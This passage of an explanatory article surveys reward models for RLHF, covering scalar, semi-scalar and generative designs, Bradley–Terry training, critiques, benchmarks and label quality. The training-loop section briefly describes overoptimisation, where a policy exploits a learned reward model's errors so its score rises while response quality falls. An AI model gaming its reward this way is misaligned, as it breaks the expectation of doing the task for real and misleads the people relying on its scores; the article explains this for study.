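# Scalar, semi-scalar and generative reward models for RLHF: accuracy, domain bias and generalisation

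## What a reward model does in RLHF, and the three families

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which one they will pick. The language model, called the policy, is then trained using those predictions. People don't read most of what the policy writes during training, so it can learn about their preferences only what the reward model's output conveys.

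Reward models come in three families, which differ in what they return. A scalar reward model returns only a number. A semi-scalar one returns a written critique and a number. A generative one returns only text, and a program then extracts a score or a choice from it. Researchers disagree about the boundaries between families, so some published comparisons between them partly reflect how the models were labelled.

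### The training loop

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example prompts and responses. They then sample two responses to each prompt from that model and ask annotators which is better. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Finally, the developers fit the reward model to these pairs, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the first response's score minus the second's. Human labels are expensive, so some developers use another language model to compare the responses.

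In the last stage the policy writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The algorithm maximises the average value of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's response and r(x, y) is the reward. The second term is a penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy π has moved from a reference model π_ref, which is normally the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The constant β sets the price of moving.

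The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, compares it to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, which returns the rewards, except that developers have to learn the reward model from data. A learned reward model has errors, and a policy trained hard enough against it will exploit them. The policy's score then keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, and so near the kind of response that the annotators compared.

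Some tasks don't need a reward model, because a unit test can check code and a known answer can check the solution to a mathematics problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, point out that most other requests have no reference answer and are judged by much more varied criteria, so a learned reward is hard to avoid for them. Reward models are also useful after training, in best-of-N sampling, where the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

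### Three kinds of output

Liu and colleagues give a compact notation for the families. Let R be what the reward model returns for a prompt and its responses, S a number (or one number per response), and C a critique, meaning text that assesses the responses. Then:

- scalar: R = S
- semi-scalar: R = (S, C)
- generative: R = C

For generative reward models, a separate extraction step turns C into something a training algorithm can use. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, uses the same three families.

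An example from Mahan and colleagues illustrates the difference. The prompt is to name two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." B is fuller, but it names three animals instead of two.

A scalar reward model scores each response to a prompt separately. For example, it might give response A 1.4 and response B 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, this gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that a person prefers A. The model outputs only the scores, with no explanation of the gap. The score usually comes from a small linear layer on top of the language model's final hidden state, which is its internal representation of the text it has just processed.

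A semi-scalar model would first write a critique of A in a sentence or two, such as "It names exactly two species but adds no detail," and then produce a numerical score. The critique is part of the input used for scoring, so a different critique can lead to a different score for the same response.

Mahan and colleagues print two real outputs from generative judges comparing responses A and B. The output from their trained model included the points that A lacks depth and that B names three species when the user asked for two, and it chose A. The output from an untrained judge covered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, described B as more comprehensive, and chose B. Both outputs are text ending in the letter of the preferred response. The text lets a reader see that the untrained judge overlooked the number of species requested, which two numerical scores would not have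 shown.

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compares how a scalar and a generative reward model score the same wrong solution to a school maths problem. The problem asks how much Tim saves by replacing a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 a month plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution misses the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 and arrives at $42, when the right answer is $34. The scalar model gave it 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The generative model, which writes out its checks, found the error and ended with "No". Its score, the average probability of the word "Yes" across repeated checks, was 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues picked the example to showcase their method, so it illustrates the two formats but is not evidence of how often either fails.

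### Where the borders run

That last score, the token-probability reward, is the main source of the confusion over labels. It is the probability that a language model gives to a verdict token, such as "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. The method looks generative because the model produces text in the ordinary way, but it also looks scalar because the experimenter ignores the output word and uses the continuous probability as the reward.

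Liu and colleagues count token-probability methods as semi-scalar, citing Mahan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues as examples, but both of those groups call their own models generative. Zhou and Li (2026) also count these methods as generative in *RMGAP*, a benchmark of how well reward models adapt to different users' preferences. They divide generative reward models into judges that output a verdict and models that supply a token probability. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), has only two main families, discriminative (their word for scalar) and generative. It treats models that write a critique and then output a number as a special type of generative model.

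Liu and colleagues list Mahan and colleagues' method as pairwise and generative when they discuss voting, which combines several judgements of the same responses into one, but they call it semi-scalar elsewhere. The inconsistency is understandable. Mahan and colleagues allow a preference to come either from the probability of the verdict token or from a count of sampled verdicts, so the same trained model can fall into either family depending on which is used. They also train a version that outputs the verdict token without writing any reasoning. Taken literally, the notation would make that version scalar, since it returns an S and no C.

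How models are classified matters because papers report findings by family, such as that "generative" models generalise better or that "scalar" models are more accurate. Two such findings can disagree because one paper included token-probability models in a family and the other did not. It is safer to check, for each result, whether the model wrote a critique before scoring and whether the score came from an output layer, a token's probability or the text itself.

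### Pointwise and pairwise scoring

A second distinction is between pointwise scoring, which gives each response its own score, and pairwise scoring, which picks the better of two. Liu and colleagues combine the two distinctions into a grid, and each cell contains a known method.

| | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Bradley–Terry reward model | PairRM |
| Semi-scalar | CLoud | LLM-as-a-judge, read through token probabilities |
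| Generative | DeepSeek-GRM | LLM-as-a-judge, read through its written verdict |

The Bradley–Terry model is in the pointwise column although it trains on pairs, because once trained it can score a single response. PairRM takes two responses together and returns one number, which is positive if the first response wins and negative if the second does. CLoud writes a critique of a response and then scores it. LLM-as-a-judge means prompting a language model to compare two answers. In the well-known prompt that Lambert reproduces, the model is told to give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie, and to disregard the order and length of the answers. DeepSeek-GRM, built by Liu and colleagues, is also pointwise, although it processes the responses together. It writes one critique covering all of them and gives each a whole number from 1 to 10.

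A pairwise model cannot score a single response, and ranking more than two requires combining the results of several comparisons. Comparing every pair among 32 responses takes 496 comparisons. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, which Mahan and colleagues get by comparing the response with a fixed reference response and converting the probability p that it wins into log(p / (1 − p)). Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, this equals the difference between the two responses' scores. In the ocean example, the 69% chance that A beats B converts back into the score gap of 0.8.

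### Accuracy and the general benchmarks

The commonest test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. With N pairs, Zhou and Li write it as

(1/N) · Σ 1[R(x, chosen) > R(x, rejected)]

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Guessing gives 50%.

Because the inequality is strict, a tie counts as a miss. Zhou and Li used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as a reward model. With the scoring strategy they label "Pointwise", it reached 43.8%, worse than guessing. Ties between coarse ratings are a likely reason. With their "Verifier" strategy, the same model reached 66.8%, not far from the 70.0% of the best scalar model. They class both strategies as generative, so how far "generative" models trail on this benchmark depends heavily on the strategy.

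Best-of-N accuracy is stricter than pairwise accuracy. It is the share of prompts on which the reward model ranks the right response above all the other candidates, so one wrong comparison makes the whole prompt count as an error. With four candidates, guessing gives 25%. On RMGAP the best result was 49.3%, compared with 70.0% for pairs. If a model with 70% pairwise accuracy made its errors independently, it would get all three comparisons right only about 34% of the time. The higher observed figure suggests that errors cluster on the same difficult prompts.

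Four general benchmarks come up again and again in this literature:

- RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse response, in four groups: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning.
- RewardBench 2, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built mostly from unpublished human prompts, has 1,865 prompts in six domains and asks for the one right response among four, except in a domain called Ties, where several answers are equally good.
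- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), the work of Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, combines 16,038 human choices between two responses with 2,555 prompts that have 32 responses each, all checked by program for correctness.
- RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios, includes best-of-N tests, and measures agreement with preferences rather than with known right answers.

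These tests differ a good deal in difficulty, so a gap between a model's raw scores on two of them may only mean that one is harder. A reward model has domain bias when it beats similar models on one kind of task and trails them on another. Liu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-GRM as free of severe domain biases, even though it gets 86.0% on RewardBench and 59.8% on the correctness half of PPE. The gap is consistent with their description because every model in their comparison drops between those two tests.

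Out-of-distribution data differ from a model's training data in topic, wording, length or source. Mahan and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 preference pairs for general instructions, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same collection (in-distribution) and on RewardBench (out-of-distribution). Zhang and colleagues tested a smaller shift in one experiment, training on puzzles with lists of two to four words and testing on lists of five and six. In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues list changes in domain, difficulty and reasoning format as separate reasons accuracy can fall. RewardBench is much further out-of-distribution for a reward model trained only on UltraFeedback than for one whose developers collected training pairs that resemble it.

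## Scalar reward models: a score from a trained output layer

A scalar reward model differs from an ordinary language model only in its last step. It turns its internal representation of a text into a single number, rather than a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one).

### From text to number

The computation starts with the prompt and the response joined into one sequence of tokens. The network produces a hidden state for each token, which is a list of numbers, typically several thousand long. Each hidden state depends on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole response. In the usual design, as Lambert describes it, the linear layer, called the reward head, reads only the hidden state of the last token, often an end-of-text marker. The head is a learned vector w, as long as the hidden state h, and the score is

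r = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Suppose hidden states had only three entries and w were (1, 0.6, −0.4). A response with hidden state (0.5, 2, −1) would score 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.1, and one with hidden state (0.5, 0.5, −0.25) would score 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9.

The head is a tiny part of the model. Training usually adjusts the layers beneath it too, so that the hidden state encodes differences in quality that a weighted sum can capture.

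### The Bradley–Terry loss

Annotators pick winners and never tell the model that a response deserves 2.1. The Bradley–Terry model's logistic link between scores and choices comes from giving each item a positive strength p and setting

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. A network's output can be negative, so developers write each strength as p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) gives

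P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the logistic function. Training looks for the weights that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the average of the negative logarithm of those probabilities, so the loss on one preference pair is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The scores of 2.1 and 0.9 from above differ by 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model gives a 77% chance that an annotator picks the first response. If the annotator did pick it, the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26. If the annotator picked the other one, which the model gave only a 23% chance, the loss is about 1.46.

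The size of the correction also depends on the label. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability the model gave to the labelled choice, which is 0.23 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. Pairs where the model confidently agrees with the label barely change it, while pairs where it disagrees change it a lot, even if an annotator mislabelled them.

Statisticians also use the Bradley-Terry formula to rank sports teams, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that reward modelling is an unusual use for it. A public chatbot arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots. In preference data, a response typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little to estimate a separate strength for each response. Reward models instead learn one function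 from hidden states to scores, so a label on one response also affects the scores of similar responses. Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained this way on fixed representations of the text recovers the true score differences as the data grow. The proof assumes that true scores exist, that they vary smoothly, and that annotators' errors follow the logistic distribution.

Real preferences can break the first of those assumptions. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce that pattern. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this and the inability to record ties among the limitations of the Bradley–Terry model.

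### Comparing scores across prompts

Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 102.1 and 100.9. The difference is still 1.2, so the probability and the loss stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, proves the more general point that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt:

σ((r_chosen + c(x)) − (r_rejected + c(x))) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

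Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore contain no information about c(x). If a poem scores 2.1 and an answer to a tax question scores 0.9, the poem isn't necessarily the better response.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its best model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to about 2.7, and that a response scoring −15 was as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one. A developer can therefore use such a model to keep the best of ten responses to a prompt, but not to discard every response below a fixed score.

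The constant does no harm in the training objective from the previous section, because it adds the same amount to the reward whatever the policy writes. The scale of the scores does matter, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty β. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. A correct ranking is enough for best-of-N sampling, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores.

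One remedy is to have annotators compare responses to different prompts, which would fix the constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason against this. They also show that, under some assumptions about how scores are distributed, annotators would make fewer errors because the responses would differ more in quality on average. But people may not be able to judge consistently whether a poem is better than a piece of tax advice.

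### Training on ratings instead of choices

Another remedy is regression. Annotators rate each response separately, and the model learns to predict the rating by minimising the squared error. Its scores then stay close to the rating scale and mean roughly the same thing on every prompt.

Regression and Bradley–Terry training used to be difficult to compare because they need different kinds of label, and the public datasets for each had different prompts and responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected both kinds of label for the same responses. Annotators rated both responses in each pair for helpfulness and four other qualities, then picked the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. Filtering out disagreements left 7,118 pairs. The researchers trained the same model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in several ways and tested the results on RewardBench.

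| Training method | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, loss scaled by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

The scaled version multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much better the annotators thought the winner was. In the worked example, a "much better" label raises the loss from 0.26 to 0.79. The margin version subtracts that number inside the logistic function, which gives −log σ(1.2 − 3), or about 1.95, a heavy penalty for a pair the model has already put in the right order. Extrapolating the combined model's weights beyond the end of training raised its accuracy further, to 94.1%.

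Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. Their results fit that conclusion, but the gaps between training methods are small. They chose among saved versions of each model by RewardBench score, which inflates every model's result on that benchmark. They also retrained the combined model without 42 prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 93.3%. That 0.4-point drop is larger than the gap between regression and scaled Bradley–Terry training.

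The two kinds of label seem to carry different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. When the researchers converted the ratings into pairs for the second stage of training, the model reached only 92.9%.

The annotators also wrote their reasons, so the researchers could train a generative judge from the same base model on the same responses. The judge reached 88.1% when trained to write a justification with its verdict, and 90.0% when trained to output only the verdict. The scalar models were more accurate and needed about as much computation as generating one token, whereas the judge could need to generate hundreds. This is good evidence about judges trained to imitate free-form human explanations on about 6,600 tasks, but weaker evidence about generative models trained by other methods.

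Most preference data have no strength labels. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to infer strength from by-products of annotation, such as the time taken to choose, because quick choices tend to reflect strong preferences. The method ranks one annotator's comparisons by speed and trains the model to give the quicker ones larger score gaps. With simulated response times, it needed 61–83% as much data to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

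### Scoring two responses together

All the models so far score each response separately. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, argued that this loses information when the responses are close in quality, which is common when capable models write both. Their ranker, now better known as PairRM, takes both responses as input at once, so its layers can compare them directly before it computes a score for each and returns the difference.

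The order of the responses affects the result, so Jiang and colleagues shuffled it during training and compared every pair in both orders at test time. That takes N(N − 1) runs for N responses, or 992 for 32. If only the best response matters, a single pass that compares the current winner with each new candidate needs 31 comparisons.

Later results show little gain from reading both responses. The baselines for DeepSeek-GRM included a PairRM and a Bradley–Terry model, both with 27 billion parameters. The PairRM averaged 69.0% over four benchmark scores, and the Bradley–Terry model averaged 68.6%.

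### A distribution over ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The model takes the language model's next-token probabilities for the digits "1" to "9" and rescales them to add up to one, so it needs no reward head. It still returns only a number, without a written critique.

The probability that the chosen response wins is the probability that a rating drawn from its distribution exceeds one drawn from the rejected response's distribution:

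P(chosen wins) = Σ_s p_chosen(s) · Σ_(t<s) p_rejected(t)

For example, suppose the chosen response is equally likely to be rated 7 or 5, and the rejected one 6 or 4. A 7 beats both possible ratings of the rejected response and a 5 beats only the 4, so the chosen response wins with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. After training, a response's score is its average rating, which in this example is 6 for the chosen response and 5 for the rejected one.

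Bradley–Terry is a special case of the continuous version of this model. If each response's quality follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) of fixed shape, and only its position varies, then the difference between two draws follows the logistic distribution, and the winning probability is again σ of the difference in positions. The ordinal model doesn't fix the shape, so it can put weight on both 3 and 8 when annotators disagree about a response, which a single score can't represent.

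Swapping the ordinal loss for the Bradley–Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1% to 2.1%, depending on the benchmark. Taking the most probable rating instead of the average lowered it by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because this produced so many ties. The researchers also added labels of good, normal or bad, which push a response's probability into the top, middle or bottom third of the scale. The labels left the model's average accuracy almost unchanged (73.9%, against 74.2% without them) but roughly halved the gap between its confidence and its accuracy on RewardBench. They also address the comparison of scores across prompts more directly than the ordinal loss does.

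### What the label leaves out

In the ocean example, a label in favour of "Dolphin and shark." could have several explanations. That response has the right number of animals, but it is also shorter than the other response and isn't a full sentence. The Bradley–Terry loss falls by the same amount whichever of these features raises the score.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that Bradley–Terry models suit only qualities that matter everywhere and are visible on the surface. An annotator weighs several qualities, such as accuracy and politeness, and the weights change with the question, but the label records only which response was chosen. A scalar model has to infer the weights from patterns across the whole dataset, so if most chosen responses are detailed or polite, it may reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant.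 In mathematics, it may reward a detailed solution because detail is easier to detect than correctness. The argument is theoretical, and the paper proposes a generative alternative.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for the underlying worry. It reports scores on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong responses separately from their content. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, an earlier scalar model, scored 88.9% when the better response also had the more elaborate style, but only 42.1%, below chance, when the worse response did.

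A reward model can also learn the preferences of whoever labelled its training data. In RewardBench's Chat Hard group, people labelled some subsets and GPT-4 labelled others. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' best model trailed an earlier version of the same Skywork model by at most 2.2 points on the human-labelled subsets, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the GPT-4-labelled ones. They suggest that the Skywork model did better on the latter because its training data included pairs judged by GPT-4.

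*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends training separate heads for separate qualities and adding a length penalty during training. These fixes help only with features that developers have identified. Developers can instead change the data so that fewer irrelevant features correlate with a response being preferred.

### Skywork-Reward-V2 and the value of better labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues took the second route with Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of scalar models with at most 8 billion parameters, all trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The new part is the data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million, in two stages.

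The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. Annotators checked a small set of pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run before judging it, and they could consult language models but not leave the decision to them. A reward model trained on machine-labelled pairs was then tested on the human-checked ones. For each pair the model got wrong, the system fetched eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each pair it got right, the system fetched fewer as the model's confidence rose, so the pair in the worked example, at 77%, would bring in two. A group of language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts.

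The second stage had no human labelling. The system compared the label on each remaining pair with the preference of the best reward model from the first stage, and sent pairs where the two differed to the language models for a fresh judgement. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, was a further filter.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama version averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks. Its predecessor, also a Bradley–Terry model built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 69.1%, and the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. On RM-Bench, the new model scored 86.5% even when style favoured the worse response. This counts against the view that the Bradley–Terry loss can only capture surface qualities. The loss does not specify why one response is preferred, but the training data can narrow down the possible reasons considerably.

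Several smaller experiments point to label quality as the cause:

- Adding 12 million uncurated pairs failed to improve on the model trained on the small starting set.
- Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, while human checking added 2.3.
- Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the model by 0.4 points. With the full protocol and tools, the gain was 3.2.
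- Reversing the labels on discarded pairs and adding them back raised the final average from 85.8% to 88.6%, so many of the original labels were probably wrong.

The comparisons of human and machine checking cover only the first round, because repeating the whole process for each variant was impractical. The base model also matters, and Qwen3-8B, trained on the same 26 million pairs, averaged 79.3%. Even so, better data gave a much larger gain than any new loss reported above. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also compared the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with several published variants that used modified losses, and none beat the original on average.

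### One input, one score

A scalar reward model's computation involves no randomness. A language model generating text normally samples each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different texts. A scalar reward model instead computes the hidden states for an existing text and multiplies the last one by w. Its weights are fixed after training, so a response that scores 2.1 once will score 2.1 every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between computing set-ups. The ordinal model is also deterministic, because it averages over its ratings exactly instead of sampling one. Running either model 32 times on the same input gives the same score each time, so voting over the runs doesn't change the result.

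## Semi-scalar reward models: a written critique and a score

A scalar reward model judges a response in a single forward pass, so its final hidden state has to reflect a mistake in the fourth line of a maths solution without the model redoing that line. A semi-scalar model can redo the line in its critique before scoring.

To get the score, developers can either add a reward head that reads the prompt, the response and the critique, or leave the language model unchanged and use a token-probability reward.

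### A reward head that reads the critique

The best-known model of the first kind is CLoud, introduced in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul et al., 2024). It keeps the language model's output layer and adds a reward head beside it. Given a prompt x and a response y, the output layer generates a critique c, and the reward head then computes the score r(x, y, c).

Training requires example critiques. Ideally people would write them, but Ankner and colleagues used a much larger language model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The procedure has three stages:

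1. The model learns to imitate the larger model's critiques by ordinary next-token prediction.
2. It writes its own critique of every response in the training data, and these replace the larger model's critiques.
3. The developers add the reward head and train the whole model on the new data.

The loss in the last stage is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen, c_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected, c_rejected)) + λ · L_critique

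The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss with critiques added to the input. L_critique is the negative log-probability of the critiques, and it keeps the model able to write them. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms, and its best values were 1.25 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

The second stage replaces good critiques with the model's own, which are worse, because the head receives only the model's own critiques in use. If it trains on better ones, it learns to rely on them too much. Ankner and colleagues tested this by skipping the stage. The table gives differences from a plain scalar model in percentage points, and the rows for the skipped stage combine two of their reported differences.

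| | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy, CLoud | +4.65 | +5.84 |
| RewardBench accuracy, second stage skipped | −0.95 | +2.81 |
| Best-of-16 win rate, CLoud | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| Best-of-16 win rate, second stage skipped | −1.47 | −0.67 |

The win rates come from ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. Each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct compared the pick with a stronger model's answer. Without the second stage, adding critiques made three of the four results worse.

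The comparison with the scalar model isn't quite fair. Both models learned from the 405-billion-parameter model's choice of the preferred response in each training pair, but CLoud also learned from two written critiques per pair. Some of its gain may therefore come from extra training data from a stronger model rather than from writing before scoring. The results are also dated. The larger CLoud model averaged about 83% on RewardBench, and the scalar model that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues built on a similar base soon reached 94.1%. Averaging the scores from several critiques added at most 0.7 points to CLoud's accuracy, and only on reasoning tasks.

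### The probability of a verdict

Zhang and colleagues added no reward head. They fine-tuned language models to check solutions to problems with known answers, ending with the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" In the simplest version the model answers at once. In the fuller version it writes a critique first, and the score is the average probability of "Yes" over K critiques:

r(x, y) = (1/K) · Σ P("Yes" | x, y, c_k)

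where c_k is the k-th sampled critique. Zhang and colleagues normally used K = 32. Suppose that K is 3, that two critiques find an error and lead to probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04, and that the third misses it and leads to 0.90. The score is then 0.32. They call this majority voting, but a real majority vote would return a flat "No" and lose the information that one critique in three disagreed.

Each verifier picked one solution per problem from the same set of candidates, and was scored by how many problems its picks solved. With a verifier built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, the share of school maths problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. On two kinds of word puzzle, with a 2-billion-parameter verifier, it rose from 5% to 45.3%. These gains include the improvement any decent verifier would bring. In abstract algebra, taking a single solution gave 37.9%, a scalar verifier raised that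 to 50%, and the critique-writing verifier reached 53.5%, only 3.5 points above the scalar one.

Without a critique, reading the score from the "Yes" token worked about as well as a scalar verifier or slightly better, so most of the benefit came from the critique. Training also mattered, since Gemini 1.0 Pro, the larger model that wrote the maths critiques for training, was a worse verifier when only prompted to judge, even with 32 votes. Mixing correct solutions into the training data also improved verification, though too many reduced it.

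A probability flattens out near 0 and 1, which is awkward for a reward. Responses at 0.98 and 0.999 get almost the same reward, although the model's odds of "Yes" are about 49 to 1 for the first and 999 to 1 for the second. *RLBFF* (2025) instead uses log P("Yes") − log P("No"), which gives about 3.9 and 6.9. It also extends the method beyond problems with right answers by asking whether a response satisfies a principle stated in the prompt. It applies the same formula to a model that answers immediately, which it calls scalar, and to one that reasons first, which it calls generative. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a verifier's confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning, and trains the verifier without step-by-step critiques. A written critique is probably less necessary there because the verifier has a reference answer to compare with.

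### How much the quality of the critique matters

If critiques help because of their content, better critiques should lead to more accurate scores. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* by changing only the critic. Six outside language models wrote critiques, and a reward head scored each response with its critique attached. The same critic wrote the critiques for training and testing. The training set had 5,000 human-labelled pairs. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on RewardBench's Reasoning group for three of the critics.

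| Reward model built on | No critique | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Command R+ | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B base | 54.5 | 43.1 | 69.9 | 75.0 |
| Command 35B base | 71.8 | 73.9 | 81.4 | 85.3 |
| Command R 35B | 90.3 | 74.5 | 72.8 | 87.1 |

For the two base models, stronger critics gave higher accuracy, but the weakest critic made the smaller model less accurate than it was without critiques. Command R is the 35-billion-parameter base model after further training, including on preferences. All three critics lowered its accuracy here, although GPT-4-Turbo's critiques raised its accuracy on Chat Hard from 73.9% to 82.5%. Ye and colleagues suggest that Command R had already learned to judge preferences, so critiques had less to add.

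More data had a similar effect. Training on 5,000 pairs with Command R+ critiques gave about the same accuracy as training on 90,000 pairs without them, but by 200,000 pairs accuracy was similar with or without critiques.

The reward model may just be reproducing the critic's judgement of the responses. Ye and colleagues tried to rule this out by having the critic, Command R+, rate the responses itself from 0 to 10. It got only 6.7% of the Reasoning pairs right, or 36.9% if it wrote a critique first, far below the reward models that read its critiques. But accuracy this far below chance suggests that many of its ratings were tied, so the test doesn't show that the critic's judgement was uninformative.

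Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, did without an outside critic. In their method, Critic-RM, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes ten critiques of each response, each with a rating from 1 to 10. The method keeps a preference pair only if the chosen response has the higher average rating. The same model then improves the remaining critiques, either by summarising them into new ones or by rating them and keeping the best two.

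Critic-RM also has a different training schedule from CLoud. Practising on varied critiques makes the model a better critic, but reward models tend to overfit if they see the same preference pairs more than once. Critic-RM therefore trains only on writing critiques in its first pass through the data. In the second pass, the weight on the critique loss falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, while the weight on the Bradley–Terry loss rises from 0 to 0.9. Using a constant weight or reversing the order gave lower accuracy.

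Yu and colleagues retrained the rival methods on the same base model and preference data, so theirs is the best comparison of these designs. They also measured critique accuracy by F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, on a set of reasoning problems called CriticBench.

| Model | RewardBench accuracy (%) | Critique F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 86.4 | – |
| Outside critiques (Ye and colleagues' method) | 87.3 | – |
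| CLoud | 87.6 | 81.9 |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 89.6 | 88.3 |
| Critic-RM, top-ranked critiques | 90.5 | 87.9 |

CLoud's advantage over a scalar model is only 1.2 points here, compared with 5.84 in its original paper. Critic-RM has more accurate critiques and better scores than CLoud, and it still beat the scalar model with a tenth of the labelled data. Skipping the filter lowered Critic-RM's accuracy, especially on Chat Hard. This supports the view that critique quality matters, but the filter also removes preference pairs that the model's own ratings contradict. Some of those pairs were probably mislabelled, so cleaner labels may explain part of the gain.

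Accurate critiques aren't enough for accurate judgments either. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had a critique F1 of 87.0%, close to Critic-RM's, but scored only 84.1% on RewardBench as a prompted judge. Training on preferences evidently improves accuracy beyond what good critiques provide.

Critic-RM's filter checks a critique's conclusion but not its reasoning, so it can keep critiques that reach the right conclusion for bad reasons. Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem, because a critic that guesses "Yes" or "No" is right half the time. Giving the critic a correct solution to compare with while it wrote the training critiques significantly improved their verifier, but most open-ended requests have no correct solution.

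*EnGRICH* (2026) directly compares a model's reasons for preferring a response with a person's. GPT-5.5 turns the person's written feedback on a pair of responses into a checklist of three to seven points, then matches the claims in the model's critique to those points one to one. A critique that picks the right response for reasons the person didn't give would score badly. The test covers judges that end by choosing A or B, but it would work equally well for critiques used as input to a reward head.

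### The case for separating reasoning from scoring

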